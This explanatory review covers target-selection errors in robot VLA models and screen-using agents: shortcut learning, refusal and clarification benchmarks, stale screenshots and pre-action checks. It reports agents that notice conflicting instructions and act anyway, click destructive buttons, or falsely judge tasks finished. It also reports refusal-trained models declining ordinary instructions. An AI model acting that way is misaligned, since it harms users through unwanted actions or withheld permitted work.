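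In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one, then moved that other object 10 cm from the usual pick-up place. Every time, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up, so it wasn't simply replaying stored coordinates. It chose the wrong object, then used vision to grasp it accurately. A test that measured only how smoothly the arm adjusted to a moved object would have given the robot a perfect score.

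To look for the cause, researchers ran π0.5 on one task and, at every planning step, replaced the stored results of reading its images and instruction with those from another task. The arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the substitution. With GR00T-N1.7, this happened in 121 of 200 trials. Neither robot completed the other task, which isn't surprising because the substitution also removed the robot's current view of the table.

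The stored results included the other task's images as well as its instruction, so it's unclear from the swap which of the two redirected the arm. Another analysis held the image constant. In 45 trials where π0.5 performed the wrong familiar task, the researchers compared its stored results for the altered instruction with those for each of ten demonstrated instructions. In 34 of the trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot performed. When they compared only the instructions' wording, that was true in only 22. The model's internal state therefore seems to reflect which familiar task the instruction has triggered.

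### Why the demonstrations allow a shortcut

If the soup was at place A in every demonstration, the rules "go to the soup" and "go to A when asked for soup" produce the same movements, so training can't distinguish between them.

Chen and colleagues express this in terms of the training goal that π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 share. The ideal velocity is

v* = E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ ]

Here a is the demonstrated movement, a₀ is the random noise the drafts start from, and a_t is the draft at stage t. The scene is s and the instruction is ℓ. E is the average over the demonstrations that match everything to the right of the bar. If an instruction always comes with nearly the same movement, removing s barely changes the average. A model can then score well in training without using the scene to choose a destination.

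More demonstrations of the same kind don't fix this. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original LIBERO set, success on tasks with swapped objects or new requests stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

The argument shows that a shortcut fits the data, but not which one a model will learn. In most LIBERO tasks, the scene also determines the movement, so a model could just as well ignore ℓ and rely on s. That may be why the six models learned different shortcuts from the same benchmark. LIBERO's Goal tasks are an exception because all ten share one scene, so the instruction has to play some part in the choice.

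### Training on pairs of scenes

The remedy in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* is to make the instruction insufficient. Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) uses pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction, ℓ, but different scenes, s and s′, which require different movements, a and a′. Both members of a pair contribute to the same training step:

L_ECT = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

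L is the ordinary penalty for departing from a demonstrated movement. To make the second demonstration in simulation, the software mirrors the scene, transforms the gripper's path to match, and carries out the new movement. It keeps the result only if the task succeeds.

In their first attempt on LIBERO's Object tasks, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes front to back, and success on the original, unaltered tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The main landmarks appeared in similar parts of the camera image before and after mirroring, although the robot had to move differently. With these pairs, the model could not rely on the instruction alone, but it had no clear visual cue to use instead. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, made the two scenes look different and restored performance on the original tasks.

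In a controlled comparison, ECT raised π0.5's average success rate with swapped objects from 36% to 59%, and with new requests from 21% to 28%. Most of the gain with swapped objects came from the new demonstrations. Training on both members of a pair together added 2 to 5 points on three sets of tasks and nothing on the Object tasks.

The trained model also improved only on distinctions that the new data contained. In the Spatial tasks, the demonstrations varied the destination but always involved a bowl. When the instruction named a new destination, the trained model wrongly put the bowl at the old one in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the original model. When the instruction named a different object, the trained model still picked up the bowl.

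For a test on a real robot arm, Chen and colleagues trained each model on 400 demonstrations. One model's demonstrations all came from a single layout, while the others' were spread over four.

| Test on the real arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| New positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| New objects in new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |

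The amount of data is constant here, unlike in the real-arm comparison by Rasouli and colleagues, so the rise from 3 to 30 comes from the variety of the data. The further rise from 30 to 35 is small enough to be chance.

### When the scene outweighs the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, attribute the error to models relying on the scene instead of the instruction. They first removed the instructions from the original LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of them, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%, compared with 94% to 97% with instructions. On the Goal tasks, where the scene doesn't show which task is wanted, none of the models completed more than about 10% without instructions.

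Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's layouts and assigns 50 new tasks that are possible in them. Some tasks target objects that were only in the background during training, and others target objects the model had never handled. The researchers call it a counterfactual failure when the robot carries out the familiar task instead of the new one.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the original task's object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
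|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 with guidance, no training | 40.5% | 59.8% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 with guidance from a trained vision-only model | 46.3% | 52.2% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

*Averages over the four parts of LIBERO-CF. A robot can touch both objects in one trial.*

When Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from one set of scenes, the three models touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. Many of the failures therefore depended on a familiar distractor being present.

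The last two rows of the table use their remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). It compares the movement the model plans with the instruction to the one it plans without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω·(a_with − a_without)

For π0.5, ω was 1.5. The version without training computes a_without by leaving out the instruction. The other version trains a separate model that never receives instructions.

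On a real arm, CAG with the trained model raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the right object by 9.4 percentage points and its success rate by 17.2. Training on two extra demonstrations of each of four rarely demonstrated tasks also helped, raising success on those tasks from 3 of 40 trials to 22 without CAG, and from 8 to 30 with it. CAG can't give the robot a skill it lacks, and it makes each planning step take about 1.6 times as long.

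### How far the accounts conflict

Researchers agree more closely on the measurements than on the explanations. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on three of the four parts of LIBERO-CF and got success rates of 24.7%, 5.6% and 6.5%, while Fang and colleagues had reported 24.4%, 5.8% and 6.9%. For tests with swapped objects, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* also report success rates for π0.5 within two percentage points of each other on the three task sets they share.

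Studies disagree about which shortcut π0 uses. Fang and colleagues describe its failures as vision shortcuts, but in Zhang and colleagues' *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0 never went to the scene's usual place in 200 trials with a new request. The choice of scenes may explain the difference. Each of LIBERO's Object tasks puts its target in one of only two places, so the training place of a newly requested object can easily be the same as the scene's usual place. LIBERO-CF would count a reach there as an attempt at the old task, even if the arm went there because of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues left out scenes with this overlap, so their result is better evidence.

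LIBERO-CF also includes requests for objects, such as a cookie box, that appeared only in the background during training. Because these objects were never targets, the robot has no location from training to associate with the instruction, so the scene may have more influence in those tasks.

The scene explanation is well supported for OpenVLA-OFT, which followed the scene in every trial with a new request and did best without instructions. π0.5 appears to respond to both the scene and familiar instructions. It completed half of the original tasks with no instruction, and often went to the training place with both routes closed. But a familiar request for another object usually sent it to that object's training place. Perhaps the scene supplies a default place, which a familiar instruction can replace with a different remembered one.

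Most of the 381 trials can't settle this question. In Chen and colleagues' account, the robot matches an altered instruction to the most similar one from training, which may be the original. Continuing the original task is therefore consistent with both their account and a scene shortcut. The 59 trials in which the robot switched to another demonstrated task are more informative, because switching would be unexpected if it had ignored the instruction.

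Chen and colleagues also write that the models don't combine language and vision to select the required action. This claim is too strong for π0.5, whose image route does combine them in some trials before the direct route overrides it. The claim fits π0 better. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in at most 2.2% of trials with swapped objects on any set of tasks, but without a test of its routes, it is unclear whether the model loses track of the object or finds it and then overrides that result.

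The best remedy depends on which explanation is correct. CAG strengthens the instruction's whole effect, which should help when the scene causes the error but can make an instruction shortcut worse. In the invented example, suppose the instruction's two effects add up to (0.4, 0.3). Without the instruction, the velocity would be (0.6, −0.3), and CAG with ω = 1.5 gives (1.2, 0.15), which still points almost straight towards the training place.

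Zhang and colleagues tested CAG on scenes where objects had been moved. It raised π0.5's correct reaches for the orange juice from 14 to 47 out of 50, but reduced those for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5. In most of the soup trials, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been during training. On LIBERO-CF, which changes the request but not the objects' positions, CAG and PSG completed almost the same share of tasks (17.9% and 18.2%).

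Neither form of guidance helps much if the model can't locate the object, as π0's results with PSG show. Varied demonstrations can teach a model to use the object's position, but someone has to collect or construct them for each distinction that matters. When researchers retrained all of π0.5's parameters, ECT reached 40.8% success on the Object tasks with swapped objects, the same as PSG achieved without training. When they froze the language model, ECT reached 70.8%, but a model trained the same way without ECT reached 38.3%, so part of the higher score came from how they trained both models.

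## What agents do when the target is missing or ambiguous

Many instructions don't identify exactly one object. The user may ask for a program that isn't installed, or for "the bowl" when there are three. Better perception and a stronger link between seeing and moving don't help in these cases.

### Three ways a reference can fail

- **Missing target.** No candidate matches. For example, the user asks for the Firefox browser, but the screen shows only the mail program Thunderbird. The agent should check other places where the target might be, then report that it can't find it.
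- **Ambiguous target.** Several candidates match equally well. The agent should ask which one the user meant, unless any of them would do.
- **Misdescribed target.** The instruction fits one candidate, but the user meant another. For example, the user asks the agent to click the back arrow to reply to an email. The agent should point out the conflict instead of clicking.

An agent can't detect a misdescribed target just by checking that the description matches exactly one object, as Pasula and colleagues require. It needs other evidence, such as the user's stated goal. Without any, it can only ask the user to confirm its choice before acting.

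### Why models act anyway

Many screen models learn only from examples in which the target is present and the answer is a location. Similarly, π0.5 produces a movement whatever the instruction. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, robots grasped at the place where a removed object had been.

Developers can easily give an agent a way to decline to act. *EchoPath* (2026), a system that lets screen agents replay remembered steps, prompts its model to answer "located: false" if the target is missing or ambiguous. But the model may not use this option, and training can discourage it. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct click or a justified refusal, and nothing otherwise. To maximize its expected score, it should refuse only when the chance that the target is missing is higher than the chance that its best click is correct. If those chances are 5% and 30%, it should click.

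*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes two common patterns. Some agents follow the instruction without checking whether it makes sense. Others mention the problem in their written reasoning and then act anyway.

### Refusing when the target is missing

OSWorld-G, the set of desktop screenshots used in several of the clicking studies, includes 54 examples with no valid target. In one, the instruction is to click the email address of Cindy Williams, who doesn't appear on the screen. Xie, Deng and colleagues included these examples because such instructions can come from a planning model's mistakes as well as from users (*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, 2025).

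| Model | Correct refusals | Overall accuracy on OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Operator | 0% | 40.6% |
| Jedi-7B | 7.4% | 54.1% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 18.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 45.2% |
| LookAgain-32B (2026) | 50.0% | 75.7% |
| LookAgain-8B (2026) | 57.4% | 73.0% |

The overall score is a poor measure of refusal, since a model that never refused could still reach 90% by getting the other 510 examples right. The refusal scores are also imprecise. LookAgain-8B's 57.4% is 31 correct refusals out of 54, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 70%.

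Jedi-7B refused only four times, even though its training included refusals. Xie and colleagues made about 2.7 million refusal examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, and trained on a random 5% of them. These random pairs may have been too easy. An instruction about a spreadsheet is plainly out of place on a map, whereas a request for Firefox looks reasonable on any desktop. GUI-HalluBench also uses invented targets to test whether models can recognize that a target is missing.

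Training a model to refuse can also make it worse at ordinary clicking. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LookAgain*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning with and without refusal examples:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | VenusBench-GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1% | 23.3% | 61.5% |
| Trained without refusal examples | 55.7% | 31.9% | 66.6% |
| Trained with refusal examples | 47.6% | 26.2% | 65.4% |
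| LookAgain-8B | 60.2% | 38.8% | 69.8% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the target is always present, the refusal examples removed nearly all the benefit of training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the model refusing ordinary instructions. This fits the points argument above, because targets on ScreenSpot-Pro are small and the model's best click is often unlikely to hit, which increases the incentive to refuse. The loss on VenusBench-GD was smaller, but its score includes examples with missing targets, so better refusals may have offset some worse clicks.

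LookAgain avoids much of this drawback by letting the model check its first guess before committing to it. The model proposes a location, and the software marks it with a red dot and returns a close-up. The model can then accept that location, propose another, or declare the instruction impossible. LookAgain also learned from examples by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That training stage alone raised the UI-Vision score from 23.3% to 37.5%, so the second look doesn't account for all of LookAgain's advantage.

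Refusal rates also vary with the test set-up. *LookAgain* reports that the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B correctly refuses 57.3% of the time on VenusBench-GD's missing and ambiguous targets, while Huang and colleagues report 19.2%. Different prompts may explain the gap.

### Instructions that conflict with the goal or the screen

Huang and colleagues tested both missing and misdescribed targets. They had VLMs alter real phone instructions, and people checked the results. Some altered instructions contradict themselves, such as a request to click the delete button to save a file. Others don't match what's on the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. In both cases, the correct response is to stop and report the conflict.

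Without special prompting, the ten models got about 74% of ordinary instructions right on average, but stopped for fewer than 10% of the conflicting ones. A prompt to check the instruction first helped some models far more than others:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instruction contradicts itself | Instruction doesn't fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% → 76.2% | 4.4% → 50.6% | 1.1% → 48.4% |
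| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% → 67.2% | 31.5% → 58.5% | 11.5% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% → 76.6% | 9.4% → 47.0% | 7.4% → 36.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% → 73.8% | 0.9% → 2.2% | 2.0% → 4.0% |

*Correct responses without and with the prompt.*

The researchers then added a method that changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the input. Using pairs of ordinary and conflicting instructions, they found a direction in which the activations shift when there is a conflict. If the activations for a new instruction point far enough in that direction, the software adds a second set of numbers to them that makes stopping more likely. Across five open models, the prompt and this method together raised correct stops from 6.9% to 58.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary instructions from 75.8% to 73.2%. When the software added the second set of numbers for every instruction,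 UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary instructions fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common bad instructions are. They made up almost half of the test, but suppose they are 1 in 100 in real use. Out of 10,000 instructions, the method would add about 52 correct stops and lose about 260 ordinary successes. It would then be worthwhile only if acting on a bad instruction were at least five times as harmful as failing an ordinary one.

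Conflicts are also harder to catch when they appear during a task, such as when the agent opens a page and the target isn't there. In a small test of 50 such tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of them on its own, in 12% with the prompt, and in 36% with the full method.

### Keeping a set of candidates

When several objects could be the target, an agent can keep all the plausible ones and ask for clarification if there is more than one. This requires a rule for what counts as plausible. KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023), a method for robots that plan with a language model, defines plausibility using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into sets of options with a known error rate.

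1. The researchers collect N calibration tasks for which they know what the user wanted. For each one, the model gives every option a probability, p.
2. They compute 1 − p for the right option in each task. A high value means that the model gave the right option a low probability.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the N values from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
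4. In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Suppose there are 19 calibration tasks and ε is 0.1. The position is then 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th value is 0.72, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.28. All numbers in this example are invented, including the probabilities for three similar bowls below.

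| Instruction | Navy bowl | Teal bowl | Grey bowl | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring the bowl" | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Keeps all three and asks which |
| "Bring the blue bowl" | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Asks whether the user means navy or teal |
| "Bring the dark blue bowl" | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Brings the navy bowl |

The method guarantees that the set contains the right option in at least 90% of tasks on average. If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 calibration tasks, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 ranks when all the values are sorted, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model will produce larger sets and more questions.

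The guarantee fails if the new tasks differ from the calibration tasks, such as when the robot moves from a kitchen to a workshop. It also limits the error rate across all tasks, not the rate among tasks in which the robot acts alone. If the robot asks for help in 80% of tasks, all the errors could fall in the 20% where it acts alone, and half of its unassisted actions would be wrong.

The probabilities of the robot's options add up to one even when the target is missing, so KnowNo includes an option for "something not listed". KnowNo's guarantee also covers misdescribed targets if the calibration tasks include them, because the researchers score each task by what the user actually wanted. But in any single case, the robot may still narrow its options to a single wrong one and act on it.

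### How often agents ask

Most VLAs act on an instruction without asking for clarification. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) gives the example of a robot told "Give me the mug" when there are several mugs, and proposes that the robot switch between asking questions and moving. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, describes other remedies, such as prompting the robot's model to state where the target is before the robot moves. *CLARA* (2026) found that VLMs without specific guidance overestimate how well they can interpret vague commands, but leaves tests on robots in real environments to future work.

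*EgoUseBench* counted how often screen agents ask a question when a request is ambiguous. In 28 of its tasks, the agent saw video from a camera worn by the user and had to shop or find a tutorial for an item in view, but the request matched more than one item. The agent could ask a question at any step, but six models did so in only 3 of 168 runs. Those three runs all succeeded.

The agents that didn't ask often succeeded anyway. GPT-6.1 Terra, the best of the six, completed 23 of the 28 tasks. Reviewers examined 78 successes by four models and found that in 69 the agent had chosen an item before it had enough information to tell which one the user meant. The benchmark scores only the final result, so a lucky guess counts as much as a justified choice. When the full request was written out as text, Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both completed all 28 tasks, up from 23 and 14. The agents also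 no longer had to interpret the video, so the gain isn't due to clearer requests alone.

Asking more often doesn't help if the questions are poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with the requirements.

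Within the same task, four models scored higher in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five scored lower. The simulated users may be partly responsible, because 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

Asking questions matters more when the agent can't proceed sensibly without an answer. In *AmbiBench* (2026), AutoGLM, a phone agent that can't ask questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Fairy, which could ask, was weaker on clear instructions but did better than the strongest of the other agents on the ambiguous tasks.

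### When a question is worth its cost

Users don't seem to mind agents asking questions, though an agent that checks every click with them saves them very little work. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people set tasks for pairs of anonymous agents and vote for the better one. The 12 agents were mostly models from 2025. Users tended to prefer agents that asked well-judged questions, even if the agent didn't finish the task, and the researchers list asking too little among the agents' common failures.

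An agent can limit its questions by asking only when the expected loss from a wrong choice (the chance of the error multiplied by the loss it would cause) exceeds the loss from interrupting the user. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds of the user's time. If a robot has a 10% chance of fetching the wrong bowl and swapping it takes 30 seconds, the expected loss is 3 seconds, so the robot should fetch one without asking. If there is only a 2% chance that "Pay now" is the wrong button, but recovering the payment would take an hour, the expected loss is 72 seconds, so the agent should ask.

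Current agents respond to what the user says about checking, which is simpler than weighing consequences. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked the user in 78% of runs when the user had requested a review first, but in only 16% when the user had told them to go ahead.

A developer could also account for the consequences of mistakes by setting KnowNo's error rate, ε, lower for irreversible actions. A lower ε requires more calibration data, with at least 99 calibration tasks needed for an ε of 0.01. With fewer, the method has to keep every option, so the robot asks every time.

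## How target errors arise and spread over many steps

An agent that picks the right button can still press the wrong one if the screen changes before its click arrives. The tianpan.co blog post *The GUI Agent That Clicked the Right Button on the Wrong Screen* describes an agent that decides to click "Confirm" at (840, 612). Before the click arrives, a dialog opens with its "Delete" button at that point, and the agent deletes something instead. The agent had read its screenshot correctly, but the screenshot was out of date, so in deictic terms it kept a binding after the screen had changed.

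### The delay between looking and clicking

Most of the delay comes from the model, which takes several seconds to process a screenshot and write its answer. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured how long an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took from capturing a screenshot to sending the action. Over ten OSWorld tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. This is a small sample from one set-up, and the delay depends on how long a model reasons.

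During those seconds, a notification may cover the target, or new results may load at the top of a list, so that the third position holds a different item. The agent's own previous action may also have started an animation that is still running when the software takes the screenshot, so the agent clicks where a sliding menu used to be.

Waiting longer after each action helps with animations, but no single waiting time suits every step. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the screen took to settle after an action on OSWorld. The median was 1.22 seconds, but after one action in a hundred, the screen took 15.8 seconds or more to settle.

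### How often the target itself changes

Su and colleagues recorded the screen ten times a second while agents worked on 100 OSWorld tasks. With Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the screen changed between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps. But among actions aimed at a particular place on the screen, the area around that place had changed in only 1.2%. The figures for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, were 17.2% and 1.1%.

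Both figures measure how often the screen changes, not how often the agent clicks the wrong target. The larger one includes almost any change bigger than a blinking cursor. The smaller one includes cases where at least 5% of the patch around the target looks different, which could happen when a button merely lights up. The rate of wrong clicks from this cause on OSWorld is therefore probably below 1.2%.

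In OSWorld, little happens until the agent acts. The same researchers also used DynaCU-Bench, whose web pages include live dashboards, rotating carousels and games. When they switched off their system's final check before each action, the target had changed in 15.9% of targeted actions. In one game, the agent had to click a cyan square. The squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have hit an orange square. Ordinary office work probably falls between the two benchmarks.

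A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this problem, and the screen has more time to change when a model reasons for longer. The MiMo agent failed every run on 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, with or without the researchers' system. On those tasks, it took an average of 9.1 seconds to generate each step, and what it needed to see or click often changed before it finished.

### Clicking a place or naming an element

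*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a real example from the Forbes homepage. The agent picks a spot to click so it can continue reading. Before the agent clicks, a late-loading advertisement covers part of that spot, so the click opens the advertiser's page.

To test such cases systematically, the researchers built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five real websites. On one page, an advertisement appears late in item A's slot and pushes the item away. On another, a carousel rotates from advertisement A to advertisement B. The researchers ran ten open-source agents on these pages.

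Agents that clicked by coordinates failed when the layout changed, but agents that named an element from the page's structure often succeeded because the browser applies the click to that element wherever it has moved. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails instead of clicking something else. How an agent acts mattered more here than the input it receives. The Midscene agent reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it was as fragile as the agents that use only screenshots.

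Naming the element doesn't help if the target stays in place but the result of clicking it changes. In one test, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has looked at the page. "Buy" is still the right button, but clicking it is now a mistake. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. The researchers used their own pages and made the changes after the agent looked but before it acted, so the results show which designs are vulnerable but not how often this happens on ordinary websites.

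### Interruptions that are already on the screen

An agent has a better chance of handling a dialog or advertisement that is visible in its screenshot, because it can ignore or close it, but it often does neither. Su and colleagues cite *Caution for the Environment* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) as earlier evidence that distracting content misleads agents.

*RealGUINoise* (2026) tests seven agents on pairs of tasks, one clean and one with added interference, using 42 ordinary kinds of interference. The interference consistently lowered task performance and increased unsafe behaviour. It also substantially changed the agents' routes, even when they finished the task, so success rates don't fully capture the disruption. A lower success rate also doesn't show whether an agent clicked the intruding element or went wrong in some other way.

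A program's own start-up dialog can cause as much trouble as an advertisement. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software that materials scientists use. One program, JADE, opens with a dialog that accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its own data there gets stuck. ByteDance's model Doubao-seed-1-8 completed five of the 20 JADE tasks when given instructions that included closing this dialog, and one without the instructions. The instructions also covered other parts of the workflow, but the researchers name the dialog as a main cause of the failures.

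Irrelevant content can also come from the agent's own memory. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from similar past tasks, and an AI judge labelled its failures on OSWorld. Misunderstandings of the task fell from 82.6% to 75.0%, but localization errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. The researchers blame this increase on unrelated material in the old screenshots. When they stored only small crops around the places where earlier actions had taken effect, every kind of failure they tracked was less common than with no memory.

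### From one wrong click to nineteen data grids

Wu and colleagues also read through Doubao-seed-1-8's runs by hand. About 30% of the runs they inspected in graphical programs contained at least one grounding error, in which the agent planned a valid action but clicked the wrong control or opened an unintended panel. This figure therefore includes both target selection errors and localization errors. The agent corrected itself in half of these runs and never recovered in the other half. These numbers come from a manual reading of one model's runs, so they are only a rough guide to other agents.

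In one run, the agent had to display two X-ray spectra together in Avantage, a program with many similar-looking toolbar icons. Each wrong click on an icon opened another data grid. The agent was on grid 14 by step 20 and grid 19 by step 40, and it used up its 50 steps without selecting both spectra. A single unwanted grid would have done no harm, but the agent failed because it kept making the same kind of mistake.

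A wrong click also changes the next screenshot, so the agent has to continue from a state it didn't plan for. If it assumes that the click worked, it may choose an action that makes sense for the screen it expected but not for the actual one. Agents can also misjudge their progress without a wrong click. In another Avantage run, the agent took a tab that is highlighted by default as a sign that it had finished, and stopped after six steps with no data loaded.

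Repairing only the latest step may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues designed SHIELDA to trace a failed action back to the reasoning that caused it. It can then repair the step, decide whether the task should continue, and restore an earlier state. They demonstrated it in a case study of a coding agent, so its value for correcting wrong clicks is untested.

### What repetition does to a small error rate

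Suppose an agent selects the right target 98% of the time, and each step is independent of the others. The chance that it selects the right target at all n steps is 0.98^n. This is 67% for 20 steps and 13% for 100 steps.

This calculation treats every wrong choice as final. If the agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of finishing without an unrepaired error is

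(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If the error rate e is 2% per step, repairing half of the errors raises the chance of finishing 20 steps without an unrepaired error from 67% to 82%. The gain depends on the kind of error. The agents that Bu and colleagues tested finished only 12.7% of tasks after a mistake involving the wrong file, column or slide. If an agent repaired only that share of its errors, the chance would be 70%. The formula slightly overestimates this chance, since repairs take extra steps and the agent can make new errors during them.

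The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because some tasks are full of lookalike icons and others have one large button on each screen. Suppose all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, where the agent is wrong at 20% of steps. The average error rate is still 2%, but the agent now completes 90% of tasks without an error.

| Assumptions for 20 steps with an average error rate of 2% | Tasks with no unrepaired error |
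|---|---|
| Independent errors, none repaired | 67% |
| Independent errors, 12.7% repaired | 70% |
| Independent errors, half repaired | 82% |
| All errors in a tenth of the tasks, none repaired | 90% |

*Illustrative calculations.*

The agent in the last row completes only about 1% of the hard tasks, even though that row looks encouraging. Repairs are also less likely when errors share a cause. If two attempts at the same click were independent, both would be wrong only 0.04% of the time. But an agent that chose an icon because it resembles the target will probably choose it again, as the run with 19 data grids suggests. Asking a different model may not help either, because models often click the same distractor.

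### Full and partial completion

Scores for whole tasks show some of this clustering. *MatToolBench* divides each task into requirements, such as opening the right file or entering a value, and reports the share of requirements met and the share of tasks fully completed.

| Model | Requirements met | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 21.0% |
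| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 8.0% |

*Results on 100 tasks in five graphical programs.*

The tasks have 3.4 requirements on average. If Doubao-seed-1-8 had an independent 52% chance of meeting each requirement, it would complete fewer than a fifth of the tasks. It completed 24%, so the requirements it met were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks.

Results on everyday software are much better. Wu and colleagues cite public results in which the same or closely related models fully completed 41.6% to 72.1% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, though with different agent software and up to 100 steps instead of 50.

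None of these scores isolates target selection errors, since an agent may also fail because it doesn't know how the program works or because it stops too early. Timing isn't the main obstacle on the hardest OSWorld tasks. The MiMo agent failed 11 of the 100 tasks that Su and colleagues used in every run, and in 27 of its 33 ordinary attempts at those 11, it ended the task itself with a wrong result. The failure labels from Choi and colleagues don't isolate target selection errors either, because their "grounding error" excludes wrong choices of target.

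### Which wrong clicks can be undone

Clicking on an empty part of a window usually does nothing, and opening the wrong menu adds a step or two. The agent can undo moving the wrong file or opening an unwanted data grid if it detects the error. A payment, a sent message or a permanent deletion may be impossible to reverse.

A reversible error can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. Wu and colleagues warn that a wrong setting in analysis software could end up in published data, and recommend that a person review an agent's work before anyone relies on it.

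Suppose a 20-step task includes one irreversible step, such as a payment. If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, the agent has a 33% chance of making at least one wrong choice but only a 2% chance of making one at the payment step. Checking only that step would miss accidental payments at other steps, as when the agent on the invoice screen clicked "Pay now" while trying to open the details. To catch such an error, the software would have to assess the risk of the element the click will hit rather than the planned action, which was harmless.

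### Checks just before the click

To catch outdated screenshots, Xu proposed a check that compares a fresh screenshot with the old one and cancels the click if the area around the target has changed, enough of the rest of the screen has changed, or an alert window has opened. Su and colleagues tested their own version of this check and a system they call NightWatch on ordinary tasks.

NightWatch uses a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to monitor the screen. Before each action, the model compares the old and new screens and answers fixed questions, such as whether the same element is still in the same place. If it estimates at least an 80% chance of a problem, the software discards the action and the agent looks at the screen again. NightWatch can also interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog appears, and it ends the wait after an action as soon as the screen stops changing.

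| MiMo-V2.6-Flash with | OSWorld success | Time per OSWorld task | DynaCU-Bench success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 66.3% | 666 s | 39.5% |
| Screenshot comparison before clicks | 67.3% | 701 s | 33.3% |
| NightWatch | 68.0% | 615 s | 44.2% |

*Averages of three runs.*

Comparing screenshots added 1.4 seconds to each checked click on OSWorld and cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps. Since targets changed in only about 1% of targeted actions, most of those clicks probably didn't need to be cancelled. On DynaCU-Bench, the comparison lowered success, mostly on live dashboards and pages with brief notifications, because it can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that matters.

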